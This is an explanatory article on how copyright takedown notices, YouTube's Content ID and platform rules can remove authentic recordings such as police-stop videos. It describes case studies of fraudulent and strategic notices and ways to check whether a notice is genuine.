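# Automated takedown systems and the suppression of authentic recordings

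## How takedown works and when it suppresses evidence

Online platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok regularly remove material that users upload, either because someone outside the platform complains or because the platform's own software or staff decide that a post breaks the rules. The best-known kind of complaint is the takedown notice, a request to remove material, usually because the sender claims to own the copyright in it. Platforms use these procedures against pirated films, scams and abuse, but they also remove authentic recordings, meaning photographs, video or audio that show what they purport to show and that nobody has altered in a misleading way. When such a recording documents misconduct by an official, a company or an armed force, removing it takes evidence out of public view, often before anyone has judged whether the complaint was sound.

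### Four ways to lose one video

Suppose a bystander films a police stop on a phone and posts the video on YouTube. The video is vertical, lasts ninety seconds and shows an officer pinning a driver to the ground while a pop song plays on the car radio.

Someone may send YouTube a copyright notice about a video. The officer in the video has no good ground for one, because copyright normally belongs to whoever filmed it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, people who merely appear in a picture most likely cannot use the procedure. A notice therefore has to come from someone who claims to own something in the video, such as the publisher of a song in it, a news station that claims the footage, or a person who falsely claims to have filmed it.

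An automatic match needs no notice. Content ID, YouTube's matching system, compares uploads with reference files that approved rights holders supply. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, the rights holder chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, run advertisements on them or only track their viewers, and can choose differently for each country. That choice makes no difference to the bystander, because YouTube now classes new vertical videos of one to three minutes as Shorts and blocks any Short longer than a minute that has an active claim. A song that a record label would allow in a ten-minute travel film, with advertisements, therefore takes the ninety-second arrest video offline. YouTube lets the uploader clear the claim by muting the song or the whole soundtrack, but muting everything would also remove what the officer said. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright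 law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, quotes the media-policy researcher Courtney Radsch on reports that American police play popular music during arrests to get footage caught in such filters, but Radsch gives no count of cases.

The platform can also remove the video under its own content rules. Software may flag blood on the pavement as graphic violence, or many accounts may coordinate to report the video so that the platform removes it, a tactic called mass reporting. These removals do not require anyone to claim ownership, so the legal procedure for answering a copyright notice does not apply, and in the United States the bystander has only the appeal that the platform chooses to offer.

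People shown in the video can also ask for its removal. Some platforms accept likeness requests from people who say a video is an AI-made imitation of them. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, if that person did not consent to its publication, whether the image is real or AI-made. If the officer's search exposed the driver's body, the driver might have good reason to file such a request, or somebody else might file one in the driver's name.

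### The American copyright procedure

Copyright has the most detailed procedure of the four routes. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, sets out what the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls a "grand bargain" between creative industries and internet companies. A platform that hosts its users' uploads owes no damages for their copyright infringements, a protection known as a safe harbor, if it cooperates with copyright owners.

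The statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, sets several conditions for the host. It must not know of the infringement or, once it does know, must act "expeditiously" to remove the material. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must name an agent to receive notices and must respond expeditiously to proper ones. It need not search its service for infringing uploads, so YouTube added Content ID voluntarily, and many of the statute's protections for uploaders do not apply to a Content ID claim.

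A proper takedown notice contains a signature, the name of the copyrighted work, the location of the allegedly infringing material, the sender's contact details and two statements. In the first, the sender declares a good-faith belief that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law authorises the use. In the second, the sender declares that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the owner. The perjury clause covers only the sender's authority to act, so an owner's agent who wrongly claims that a video infringes does not commit perjury, although a sender who knowingly misrepresents infringement can owe damages. The sender does not need a lawyer, a registered copyright or proof of ownership.

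The words "the law" in the good-faith statement include fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Someone who posts an arrest video with thirty seconds of a song in the background could reasonably argue fair use on most of these factors, but a platform doesn't have to consider that argument before removing the video.

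The platform then takes the material down. The statute sets no fixed deadline, but the Copyright Office expects larger services to act faster than small ones. To protect itself against a claim from the uploader, the platform must promptly tell the uploader about the removal. No judge or other neutral person has yet decided whether the copyright claim is right.

An uploader who disagrees with a removal can send a counter-notice, a formal request that the platform restore the material. It must identify the material and state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. The uploader therefore swears to the substance of the dispute, which the claimant does not have to do. The uploader must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and the platform forwards a copy to the claimant. Someone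 who has filmed a police officer may leave the video down rather than give a hostile complainant their home address. Even if the uploader does not respond, the claimant can ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena that compels the platform to identify them. The clerk must sign it if the papers are in order, including a sworn declaration that the claimant will use the identity only to protect copyright.

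The platform must restore the material between ten and fourteen business days after receiving a counter-notice, unless the claimant reports having gone to court to stop the uploader. The video therefore stays offline for another two to three weeks even if the claimant never responds. A claimant who wants to keep it down longer has to sue, and must first register the copyright if the work is American. A sender with no real work to register will usually be unable to sue, but can still keep the video offline for those weeks.

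To keep the statute's safe harbor, a platform must also have, and reasonably apply, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Congress did not say how many notices make someone a repeat infringer. YouTube gives a channel a copyright strike after a valid removal request and can close the channel after three. A Content ID claim does not itself bring a strike, but if the uploader disputes it without a valid reason, the claimant may respond with a removal request that leads to one.

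Because of strikes, a complaint about one video can threaten everything else the uploader has published. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) describes the case of Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, who posted short excerpts from the local public-access station's recordings of city meetings. In September 2023 the station sent YouTube three notices against fifteen videos. YouTube removed them and temporarily disabled the whole account, days before a local election. (Gedlu writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the channel.) A procedure that restores a video after ten business days could not have helped before the vote. Other complainants may be targeting the account from the start. *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* (Van der Sar) reports on a lawsuit in which a bookseller alleges that a rival hired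 a contractor to get its Meta accounts closed with false notices. The bookseller also alleges that the contractor later offered to withdraw the strikes if it deactivated its pages for thirty hours so that he could collect his fee.

The European Union has no fixed waiting period of this kind. Under the Digital Services Act, hosts are not liable for illegal uploads if they act promptly once they know of them, and anyone may notify them. A platform that removes something must give the uploader reasons, whether it relied on the law or on its own rules, and all but the smallest platforms must offer a free internal appeal and access to out-of-court dispute settlement. Large sharing sites face a stricter rule on copyright. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes them liable for infringing uploads unless they have made best efforts to obtain a licence and to block works that rights holders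 have identified to them, and have promptly removed reported works and tried to stop them from returning. In practice, sites need automatic matching to do this. The Directive therefore also requires them to leave up lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody, and to have people review disputed removals.

### Why platforms remove first

A platform that receives a doubtful notice risks far more money by ignoring it than by obeying it. The Copyright Office stresses that obeying is voluntary. A host that refuses gives up its safe harbor, but a claimant would still have to prove infringement to hold it liable. A court can then award statutory damages without proof of actual loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the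 infringement was willful. If the host instead removes the material in good faith, Section 512(g) protects it from any claim over the removal, even if the material turns out to be lawful, provided that the host follows the steps for telling the uploader and restoring the material.

Suppose a platform thinks a notice has a one in ten chance of ending in a judgment against it. Leaving the video up then has an expected cost of $75 at the lowest rate and $15,000 at the highest, before legal fees. A bystander's clip is unlikely to earn the platform even $75, and a lawyer's opinion on fair use would cost more than that. Removing the video is therefore cheaper, even though the platform thinks there is a 90% chance that the notice won't lead to a judgment against it.

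Volume makes careful reading even less likely. In Waugh's article, Radsch cites research suggesting that about 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million DMCA requests a day. If those figures are right, each reviewer would have under three seconds per request in an eight-hour day, so software must be making most of the decisions. Google says the vast majority of its DMCA removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. That is a fair reason to trust regular senders, but it does little for an uploader targeted by an unknown one. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, says even a short removal harms journalists because the news cycle moves on.

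In March 2026 the Supreme Court weakened part of this incentive. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated reports of illegal downloading. The justices reversed it 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. They held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended the infringement, which a plaintiff can show by proving that the company induced it or tailored its service to it. Knowing about the infringement is no longer enough. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that internet providers now have little reason to comply with the DMCA.

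Hosts store the copies themselves, so their legal position differs from that of companies that only carry traffic. Lawful Masses, a copyright-law site, argues that *Cox* removed much of the threat behind YouTube's three-strikes policy but left YouTube open to claims of direct infringement. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a commentary published by the George Washington Law Review, treats the liability of hosts that ignore specific notices as an open question, and lower courts have already split on it. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let a photographer's company proceed against Twitter for ignoring notices about 111 works, on the theory that the refusal made Twitter a direct infringer. The judge dismissed the claims over 38 of the works as too old. If the company proved infringement of the other 73, statutory damages would run from $54,750 to nearly $11 million. In *Will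 Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman says an appeals court could reverse every part of that decision. He also reports that another California court rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government for *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) said that the ruling did not immunise platforms that ignore piracy. A host that refuses a notice probably runs less risk than it did before *Cox*, but still more than a host that complies.

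The Take It Down Act has the same imbalance in a stronger form. Platforms face federal enforcement if they miss the 48-hour limit but no liability for removing a lawful image in good faith, and the Act provides no counter-notice process. Pressure over content rules comes instead from advertisers, governments and public anger, because American law mostly shields platforms whether they leave a post up or take it down.

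### Lawful, erroneous and strategic removals

Removing an authentic recording may be lawful. CBS News had pulled a "60 Minutes" report about deportees in a Salvadoran prison from its schedule, but in December 2025 the Canadian broadcaster Global TV mistakenly put it on its app. Copies spread, and Paramount, which owns CBS, had the report taken off YouTube accounts on copyright grounds, according to TheWrap's *Scrapped '60 Minutes' Segment Streamed in Canada By Mistake*. Nobody seriously disputes that Paramount owned the report. A critic who quoted a minute of it could have argued fair use, but the case for reposting the whole report is much weaker.

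A removal is erroneous if neither the law nor the platform's rules justified it, regardless of the complainant's intent. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, describes how a company called Media Nov Records used an automated takedown tool against Samantha Shokin's own recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube took down the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of a reporter's email. Nothing in the account suggests that the company wanted to silence her.

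In a strategic complaint, the stated ground is a pretext for getting a recording removed. Waugh relays an example from the campaign group Access Now, in which Nicaraguan news outlets received copyright complaints over videos of President Daniel Ortega's speeches on the basis that they did not own the footage. The platforms eventually restored the videos. Access Now reads the complaints as an attempt to silence criticism, and the speeches had no obvious market for a copyright claim to protect.

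These labels overlap, because "erroneous" describes the merit of a removal and "strategic" describes the purpose of a complaint. The Nicaraguan removals look like both. A complaint can also be strategic and legally sound, and the clearest example involves documents. In 1980 the Australian government went to court to stop a book of secret papers on defence and foreign policy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Australian High Court halts sensitive book* (1980) reports that the government cited national security and its relations with other countries, but won because publication would breach its copyright. Mason (2000) notes that the judge, sitting alone, refused the injunction sought on the ground of disclosure. The government enforced its copyright to keep the papers secret, but that motive did not make the copyright invalid.

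The "60 Minutes" removals raise the same problem in a milder form. According to *Global 'mistakenly' posted '60 Minutes' segment, CBS News says* (Gheciu, 2025), Sharyn Alfonsi, who reported the story, accused the editor-in-chief, Bari Weiss, of trying to appease the Trump administration. Weiss said the piece did not add enough to what other outlets had published. Paramount's copyright is equally valid whichever account is correct.

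Owning a recording does not by itself make a takedown claim valid. The artist David Choe used copyright claims to remove clips of a 2014 podcast in which he appeared to admit to a rape, a story he later said he had made up. The Freedom of the Press Foundation calls the claims baseless because posting and commenting on newsworthy excerpts is fair use, regardless of who owned the podcast. A reviewer therefore has to consider whether to remove a recording separately from whether the claim is a pretext. Removal depends on who owns the material and whether the law permits the use. Signs of a pretext are reasons to examine the claim more closely, keep a copy and warn the uploader, but they do not make a valid claim invalid.

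A genuine recording may still be unlawful to publish. Intimate images are the obvious case, and an Australian dispute is a harder one. Activists entered a goat slaughterhouse without permission and filmed inside. In August 2025, according to *Justified Hesitation* (2026), an article in the University of Queensland Law Journal, the Full Federal Court ruled that the activists held the copyright in their footage on trust for the meat company, so they could not lawfully publish it. The High Court of Australia's *Farm Transparency International Limited v. The Game Meats Company of Australia* page notes that the images were not confidential and that recording them was not in itself a legal wrong, although the trespass was. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, explains that a newspaper or an unconnected user who posted the footage would also infringe the company's copyright.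 A platform that received the company's notice would then be dealing with an authentic recording and a copyright claim that a court had upheld. The activists took the case to the High Court, which heard it on 5 May 2026. The footage was still under injunction that day, according to the Farm Transparency Project's *Dozens converge on High Court for finalé of slaughterhouse footage saga* (2026).

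## Checking whether a copyright notice is genuine

The Australian meat company could point to a court ruling that it owned the slaughterhouse footage. Most people who send a takedown notice offer only their word, because the law requires nothing more. To check a notice, a reviewer has to establish who is complaining, whether the work they claim exists, whether it predates the material they want removed, whether that material copies it, and whether an exception such as fair use permits the copying. Most of the false notices that journalists and researchers have exposed fail before the question of fair use arises, on facts that anyone can look up.

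The best-documented cases concern written articles that Google removed from its search results. These articles stay online, but few people will find them. According to Google's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* page, the company may forward the notices it receives to Lumen, a Harvard University archive that publishes them, so outsiders can study them. The procedure for YouTube videos is much the same, and the same checks apply with small changes.

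### Five things to establish

Checking the sender often takes only a search or two. In July and August 2026, just before a primary election, someone used copyright notices to hide reports about a Florida congressional candidate from Google's results. The senders used names such as Reynolds Media Group, Davenport Enterprises and Pedrick Enterprises. The Florida broadcaster WLRN could find no trace of any of them online, according to its report *'Absolute censorship'* (2026). One sender claimed to represent the Times of India. Another accused a local news site of stealing from WLRN, which had not authorised the complaint. The candidate's campaign has denied involvement, according to *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The piece also cites a newspaper's count of more than 100 articles removed in three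 weeks.

Checking a company register would have raised doubts about all of these senders, and an email to the Times of India or WLRN would have shown whether the notices sent in their names were genuine. The reviewer has to find the email address independently, because impersonators supply their own. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2021) describes complaints against Ghana Business News sent from fake Gmail accounts in the names of real authors. The site's editor sent its web host, DigitalOcean, statements from the real authors, but the host still insisted that the claim was valid. A genuine photographer may have no web presence, so if a search finds nothing, the reviewer has reason to question the sender but not to refuse the notice.

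A reviewer can check that the claimed work exists by opening the link in the notice. One of the Florida senders cited, as the original of a news article, a largely nonsensical page on Stanford University's website that happened to contain the candidate's surname. Even if the work exists, its copyright may belong to someone other than the sender, or to nobody. According to EFF, Doane University in Nebraska got a website protesting its cuts taken down by claiming copyright in a photo that an opponent of the cuts had taken for the site. Someone else sent a notice over an arrest report that the journalist Jack Poulson had published. The report was a government record from California, where nobody can copyright such records. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the sender signed the notice in Poulson's own name.

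For a phone video, the reviewer can ask the claimant for the camera's original file. The person who filmed the scene can usually produce it, and it is often longer and sharper than the posted clip, while someone who only downloaded the clip can't. Honest claimants sometimes lose files, so a missing original is only a reason to look further.

Comparing dates is quick and exposes some dubious claims. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that a company claimed Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a folk song when the company itself was about a year old. It could have bought the rights, but then it would have had a contract to show. Instead, it told the reporter that it was dropping the claim because the video had earned no money and had no views. Novaknown puts the views at 125,000.

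A reader can detect the crudest false notices by comparing the two works. On 25 March 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade magazine, published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys news websites and uses them to promote online casinos. By 30 March Google had removed the investigation from search results. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, reports that an unnamed sender had accused the magazine of copying a 2024 article in The Verge "word for word, including all images". The Verge had not complained, and the investigation was Press Gazette's own work. Google had restored it by 31 March, after the magazine asked for comment.

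In June Google removed a second Press Gazette article about the same company from its search results. A sender called DRF Corp cited a Reddit post as the original, but the post was on an unrelated subject and had since disappeared. Ponsford's follow-up, *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, reported the removal on 30 June and the article's return by 2 July. Nobody has established who was behind either notice. According to Waugh, DRF has filed more than 10,000 requests, and Google never told the magazine about either removal.

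A mismatch does not prove bad intent. Lumen's *Tell Them To Bring Out The Whole Ocean* describes notices sent on behalf of adult performers that also targeted ordinary news articles, perhaps because software had searched for words in the performers' names. One notice led Google to remove two Los Angeles Times articles. A reviewer can reject such a notice without deciding why somebody sent it.

Fair use is harder to check because it depends on legal judgment, which no archive or register can settle. EFF gives the example of No Evil Foods, which sent notices to journalists and podcasters who had used a union organiser's recordings of its managers' anti-union presentations. The recordings were authentic, and the company could at least argue that it owned what its managers had said. EFF calls their use in reporting a textbook case of fair use, and the notices stopped after EFF wrote to the company.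 The sender's assurance that no exception applies is weak evidence, because a federal court ruled in the Channel 781 case, as Gedlu reports, that even an unreasonable belief in infringement is enough.

Nobody can run all these checks on every notice. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, counting each web address separately. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 14 million hours, or a year of full-time work for some 7,700 people. Most of those requests concern piracy, so a platform could save the checks for unfamiliar senders who target news outlets or recordings of officials. It should also look at the outcomes of a sender's earlier notices, because a count alone would make DRF, with its 10,000 requests, look like an established sender.

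Before acting on a new complaint, a platform should also check whether a reviewer has already cleared the same page, which takes a single database query. In the Florida case, many of the articles returned to Google's results within hours of WLRN's inquiry, but hours later new senders complained and the articles disappeared again.

### A copy with an earlier date

A notice is harder to check when the claimant has faked an original. The claimant copies the article to a site they control, backdates the copy and cites it in the notice as the source. A reviewer who opens both links finds the same text, and the claimant's version appears to be older.

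Mostafa El Manzalawy, then an intern at Lumen, took one such notice apart in 2017. A sender called Fox18 News Network LLC had accused the New York Daily News of stealing its article about a therapy programme for teenagers. The Fox18 version bore the date 25 November 2014, one day before the Daily News report. Records kept by third parties suggest a different order:

- 26 November 2014: the Daily News publishes its report.
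- 24 August 2015: the registration of Fox18's web domain changes to a new owner, who hides behind a privacy service.
- 27 August 2015: the domain moves to a different server.
- 1 September 2015: the domain's IP address, the number that identifies the machine behind it, changes too.
- March 2016: the Wayback Machine, a service that stores dated copies of web pages, captures a news site at the address for the first time.
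- 12 April 2016: Fox18 sends its notice.

The domain records show that the address probably changed hands nine months after the Daily News report, so its new owner could hardly have published there in November 2014. An owner can update a registration without selling, so the August entry alone is only suggestive, but the move to a new server and IP address within days makes a sale much more likely. The Wayback Machine's captures of the address from 2014 and 2015 led only to dead links. Because the Wayback Machine does not save every page, a missing capture is weaker evidence than a capture, which proves that a page existed by a certain date. Here, though, the captures and the domain records agree.

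El Manzalawy then searched Lumen for similar notices, using words such as "stolen", "journalist" and "copied", and collected 42 of the same type against 52 web addresses. In 11 of them, on unrelated subjects from several countries, the writer had put a stray space before the full stop. These included the Fox18 notice and another, under a different name, about an article on the same therapy programme. He also found that ten of the 28 copy sites had registrations in Scottsdale, Arizona, and took this as a further sign of a single agency. The registrations are weak evidence compared with the punctuation, because a large domain-privacy service based in Scottsdale entered its own address for every customer who wanted to stay hidden.

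His dates also suggest a quick check of when the domain last changed owners. Where he knew both dates, the copy typically carried a date eight days before the original's, but the sender had typically acquired the domain 341 days after the original appeared. (Both figures are medians, from fewer than 30 cases each.) The check would therefore have exposed many of these copies. Google had removed 16 of the 52 addresses (31%), not counting some that it restored after press coverage. El Manzalawy chose only notices that already looked fraudulent, so this figure doesn't measure how often false notices succeed in general.

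CPJ's *US-Nigerian Sahara Reporters website reports assets frozen amid surveillance, censorship* (2019) describes how a copyright complaint took down the whole site of Sahara Reporters, which investigates corruption in Nigeria, for several hours on 16 October and again on 17 November 2019. Someone in Nigeria had complained to a company involved in hosting the site about a 2010 story, which another website appeared to have republished under an earlier date. The story itself was still missing in December. EFF's lawyers helped the outlet file a counter-notice. A host that checks archive captures should be able to date a nine-year-old story on a prominent site easily.

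Checking a domain's registration date doesn't help when the copier uses someone else's domain. Peigné (2025) reports in *Frivolous Google copyright claims 'censor' Investigate Europe gambling exposé* that, after the journalism group Investigate Europe and its partners reported on unlicensed online casinos, someone copied critical articles to the blogging service Tumblr, backdated the copies, complained to Google, and deleted them once Google had removed the real articles. Tumblr's domain is years old, so its registration date didn't expose the fakes, and anyone who checks later finds an empty page. A platform can preserve the evidence by saving a copy of the cited original on the day the notice arrives. Search Engine Journal's *Google's DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* advises publishers to keep public, timestamped copies of their work.

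Claimants can use the same trick against recordings. Someone could download the bystander's arrest video, post it on a news-like site under an earlier date and accuse the bystander of theft. YouTube records exactly when the bystander uploaded the video, whereas the claimant can write any date on their own page. The reviewer can also compare the claimed date with the date of the arrest, a check that is rarely possible with an article. If the claimed date is earlier, the notice is false, because nobody can film an arrest before it happens.

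### Campaigns in the Lumen archive

In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, described almost 34,000 notices that appeared to be deliberately fraudulent, which Lumen had received between June 2019 and January 2022. The senders relied on backdated articles, as Fox18 had. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) connects the practice to reputation-management firms, which get unwelcome material removed for paying clients.

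Lumen's follow-up, *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet*, shows how a researcher can link one copy site to another. Wayback Machine captures showed that from May 2022 newsy24.ru redirected visitors to newsy24.net, which had the same articles and design. Notices citing either site could therefore count as one campaign. All 500 notices the researcher sampled from the newer site targeted allegations of criminal activity. Lumen's first two posts on such campaigns had together counted more than 89,000 suspect notices.

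A notice's wording can also help show whether it is genuine. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, received a notice accusing it of "completely infringing" someone's texts, an odd phrase for a lawyer to use. It searched Lumen for the phrase and found 180 notices with identical text from senders whose names ended in "Media Corporation", none of which seemed to exist. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) also shows several of these senders claiming the same article, which should have alerted Google even without a search.

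Hewson Duffy's 2024 Lumen post, *Takedowns*, applies the method to a much larger set. Duffy found almost 60,000 requests about a single Russian Olympian that used one of nine stock descriptions, all of which first appeared on 14 February 2024. He notes that templates alone prove nothing, because film companies also automate their notices. The campaign was evident from the senders. On one day in June, a "Brandy Adkins" sent 14 notices from 13 jurisdictions, including Moldova, Nicaragua and Western Sahara. Several senders claimed to have written the same article, and some articles appeared as the original in one notice and as the infringing copy in another.

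This is strong evidence that the notices were false, but weaker evidence of who ordered them, because no sender confessed and the person named in an article is only the obvious suspect. False notices also don't prove that the targeted articles are true. Duffy acknowledges that some of the material about the Olympian may have been defamatory. The archive is also incomplete because it holds only what companies choose to share. Courtney Radsch, a media-policy researcher, told Press Gazette that Meta, unlike Google, does not publish its notices, so outsiders can't search for a similar campaign against videos on Facebook or Instagram.

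### Takedowns for hire

In one recent case over recordings, someone did take responsibility. In late July 2026 YouTube closed the channel of Monitori, an investigative outlet in Georgia, after three accounts complained about three of its videos. The videos covered luxury handbags belonging to a politician's wife, judges under sanctions, and a change in cigarette tax that had benefited a businessman with government links. *'I terminated this channel'* (2026), published by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that one complainant accused Monitori of copying his thumbnail design and images.

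YouTube's email included an address for that complainant, and a reporter wrote to it posing as a customer. A man replied almost at once. In their chat, he said he worked from India, charged between $3,000 and $5,000 and found his clients through referrals. He said he had closed Monitori's channel but didn't know for whom, because the order had come through another "vendor". When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 a video. He has reason to exaggerate because he sells takedowns, but his account is hard to dismiss because he answered from the address on one of the complaints. YouTube restored the channel and did not answer OCCRP's questions.

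The same article reports that Facebook removed Monitori's page days later over another false claim and restored it when the outlet objected. Reporters found no public record of the claimant's name or email address. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, lost its Instagram page in the first half of 2026 or soon after, and recovered it by filing complaints. One of the disputed posts was about a presidential decree on parliamentary elections. Reporters traced the claimant through his TikTok account and found that he was a gamer in Pakistan. He seems unlikely to hold any copyright in news of a Kazakh decree, and Instagram could have asked him about it in a single message.

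Waugh found dozens of cheaper sellers on freelance sites, offering takedown notices from €20 each. Some of their customers surely have real infringements to report, so a notice bought this way isn't necessarily false. The Monitori case shows how little a false complainant had to provide. A thumbnail is a single image, and YouTube could have asked to see the one Monitori had supposedly copied.

### Asking senders to prove who they are

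After its own encounter with invented companies, Tax Policy Associates called on Google to check the identity of anyone who sends a notice. Google already does this in a less serious setting, where it required the think tank's author to supply a passport photo and a selfie to manage the panel it displays about him. Lumen also suggested identity checks in its post on the oligarch, and Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Press Gazette that the lack of them was "bonkers". Google replied to Tax Policy Associates that it combines automated and human review, tracks networks of abuse and already looks for backdating.

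Identity checks would have stopped most of the senders described above, or at least forced them to borrow a real person's documents. They would also give victims someone to sue. In its 2023 lawsuit over fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, even Google could name only two of the people it accused. But proof of identity doesn't show who owns a recording. Media Nov Records, which claimed the Bulgarian folk song, is a real company and would presumably have passed the check.

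The law is also an obstacle, because the American statute does not require a valid notice to include proof of identity. A platform that ignores an otherwise complete notice for lack of such proof puts its safe harbor at risk. That risk may matter less since *Cox*. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reports that Google gave up a safe-harbor defence against textbook publishers after the ruling, apparently confident that it could win without one.

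Verification would burden small claimants more than large ones. A record label would verify itself once and then send a million notices. A photographer who sends two a year would go through the same procedure, perhaps with documents that the platform's software does not recognise. Some claimants also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A woman whose former partner posts her intimate selfies can use a takedown notice against him because she took the pictures, and Smith's *Weaponizing Copyright* lists the protection of intimate information among the purposes for which people now use copyright. She may not want her name in an archive, but Google's *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders* page warns that a published notice may include it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives her another route. The bystander who filmed the arrest has no such alternative if a popular account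 reposts the video, and may fear the police more than whoever reposted it.

Most objections to verifying a sender's identity are about making it public. A platform can verify who sent a notice without giving the name to the uploader or to the Lumen database, although it would then hold identity documents that hackers would want. Private checks would not reassure senders who distrust the platform or fear that a subpoena would force it to reveal their names.

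Radsch would instead require evidence of ownership, at least from anyone who complains about a news outlet, and would limit how many claims a sender can file at once. Evidence of ownership bears more directly on whether a notice is genuine. But her rule would not protect bystanders who post recordings, so it makes more sense to base the requirement on what a recording shows than on who posted it.

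The most workable arrangement is probably for platforms to act at once on notices from senders who have verified their identity or supplied evidence of ownership. A person would review other notices before removal when they target reporting or a recording of an official. The statute sets no fixed deadline, which leaves some room for a short review. Small creators could still send notices without documents but would wait a little longer for an answer.

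### Notices written with AI

There is little good evidence on how language models have changed false copyright notices. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) guesses from style alone that a chatbot wrote the March notice against Press Gazette. Dias says that AI and automation let a business send Google a thousand claims in the hope that ten will succeed. But the campaign that Duffy found had already reached 60,000 requests with nine fixed texts, so that volume did not require language models.

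Senders still use templates. A 2025 complaint from the sender who impersonated Investigate Europe and the March 2026 notice against Press Gazette both begin "The infringing news website has blatantly". The Press Gazette notice ends by demanding "immediate removal of this infringing material from Google search results", a phrase that recurs in the Florida notices four months later. The three campaigns may share an author, a seller or just a text that circulates among sellers.

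A language model could easily word every notice differently, and searches for a repeated phrase, which led Tax Policy Associates and Duffy to their findings, would then turn up much less. But rewording a notice can't change when a domain changed hands or make an unrelated Verge article match the target. Platforms also have data that Lumen's researchers never see, such as the accounts and network addresses that notices come from, and can use it to group senders regardless of how they word their notices.

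## Judging an automatic copyright match

Automatic matching produces far more copyright actions than notices do, and it gives a reviewer less to check. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* lists more than a billion Content ID claims in the second half of 2023, over 99% of all copyright actions on YouTube. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* puts the 2024 total at over 2.2 billion. The reviewer of a Content ID claim has no suspicious email address or backdated web page to examine, and knows only that part of a video resembles a file in YouTube's database.

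### How a match happens

To search for a song, a record label first gives YouTube a reference file, which is simply a copy of the recording. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the company admits only owners of exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people often upload. A label or film studio qualifies easily. Someone who has filmed one arrest doesn't, so Content ID can act against the bystander's video but won't search for copies of it. (YouTube gives about three million channels a simpler tool for that.)

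The software then reduces the reference file to a fingerprint, a compact numerical description of how it sounds or looks. Copyright fingerprints are perceptual, meaning that they describe features a listener would still recognise in a poor copy. An ordinary checksum, which computers use to test whether two files are identical, would not work because it changes when someone saves the song in another format. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a survey of automated media analysis, explains that perceptual methods suit copyright enforcement because pirates may alter their copies to avoid identification.

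YouTube does not publish the details of its matching method, but a common technique for identifying music records the strongest frequencies in each short stretch of sound and the time between them. Traffic, shouting and a cheap microphone add other frequencies, but enough of the strong ones usually remain for a computer to recognise a song playing on somebody else's phone.

Content ID compares each new upload with the reference fingerprints and looks for a matching stretch, which can be short. In a 2020 white paper, EFF put the threshold at under ten seconds, based on anecdotal evidence, and cited a ten-hour video of white noise in which a claimant had matched less than one second. Matches can also appear long after the upload, because YouTube checks existing videos when it adds new reference files or changes its algorithm. A recording of a protest can therefore stay up for a year before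 it receives a claim.

Finally, YouTube applies the rights holder's preset policy for each country: block, track or monetise (run advertisements and collect the revenue). One song may have several rights holders because, as YouTube's *Content ID for music partners* explains, the system treats the recording and the composition as separate assets, and each composition can have several shares. YouTube's *Restrictions on claimed music* says that a song is unavailable worldwide if any of its rights holders does not allow its use. A publisher with a small share of a song can therefore block an arrest video that the record label would have left up.

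### Recognition, ownership and permission

A reviewer has to establish whether the software recognised the right work, whether the claimant owns it, and whether the uploader was allowed to use it. Content ID checks only the first. It relies on the claimant's word for ownership, and its only information about permission is the policy the claimant chose.

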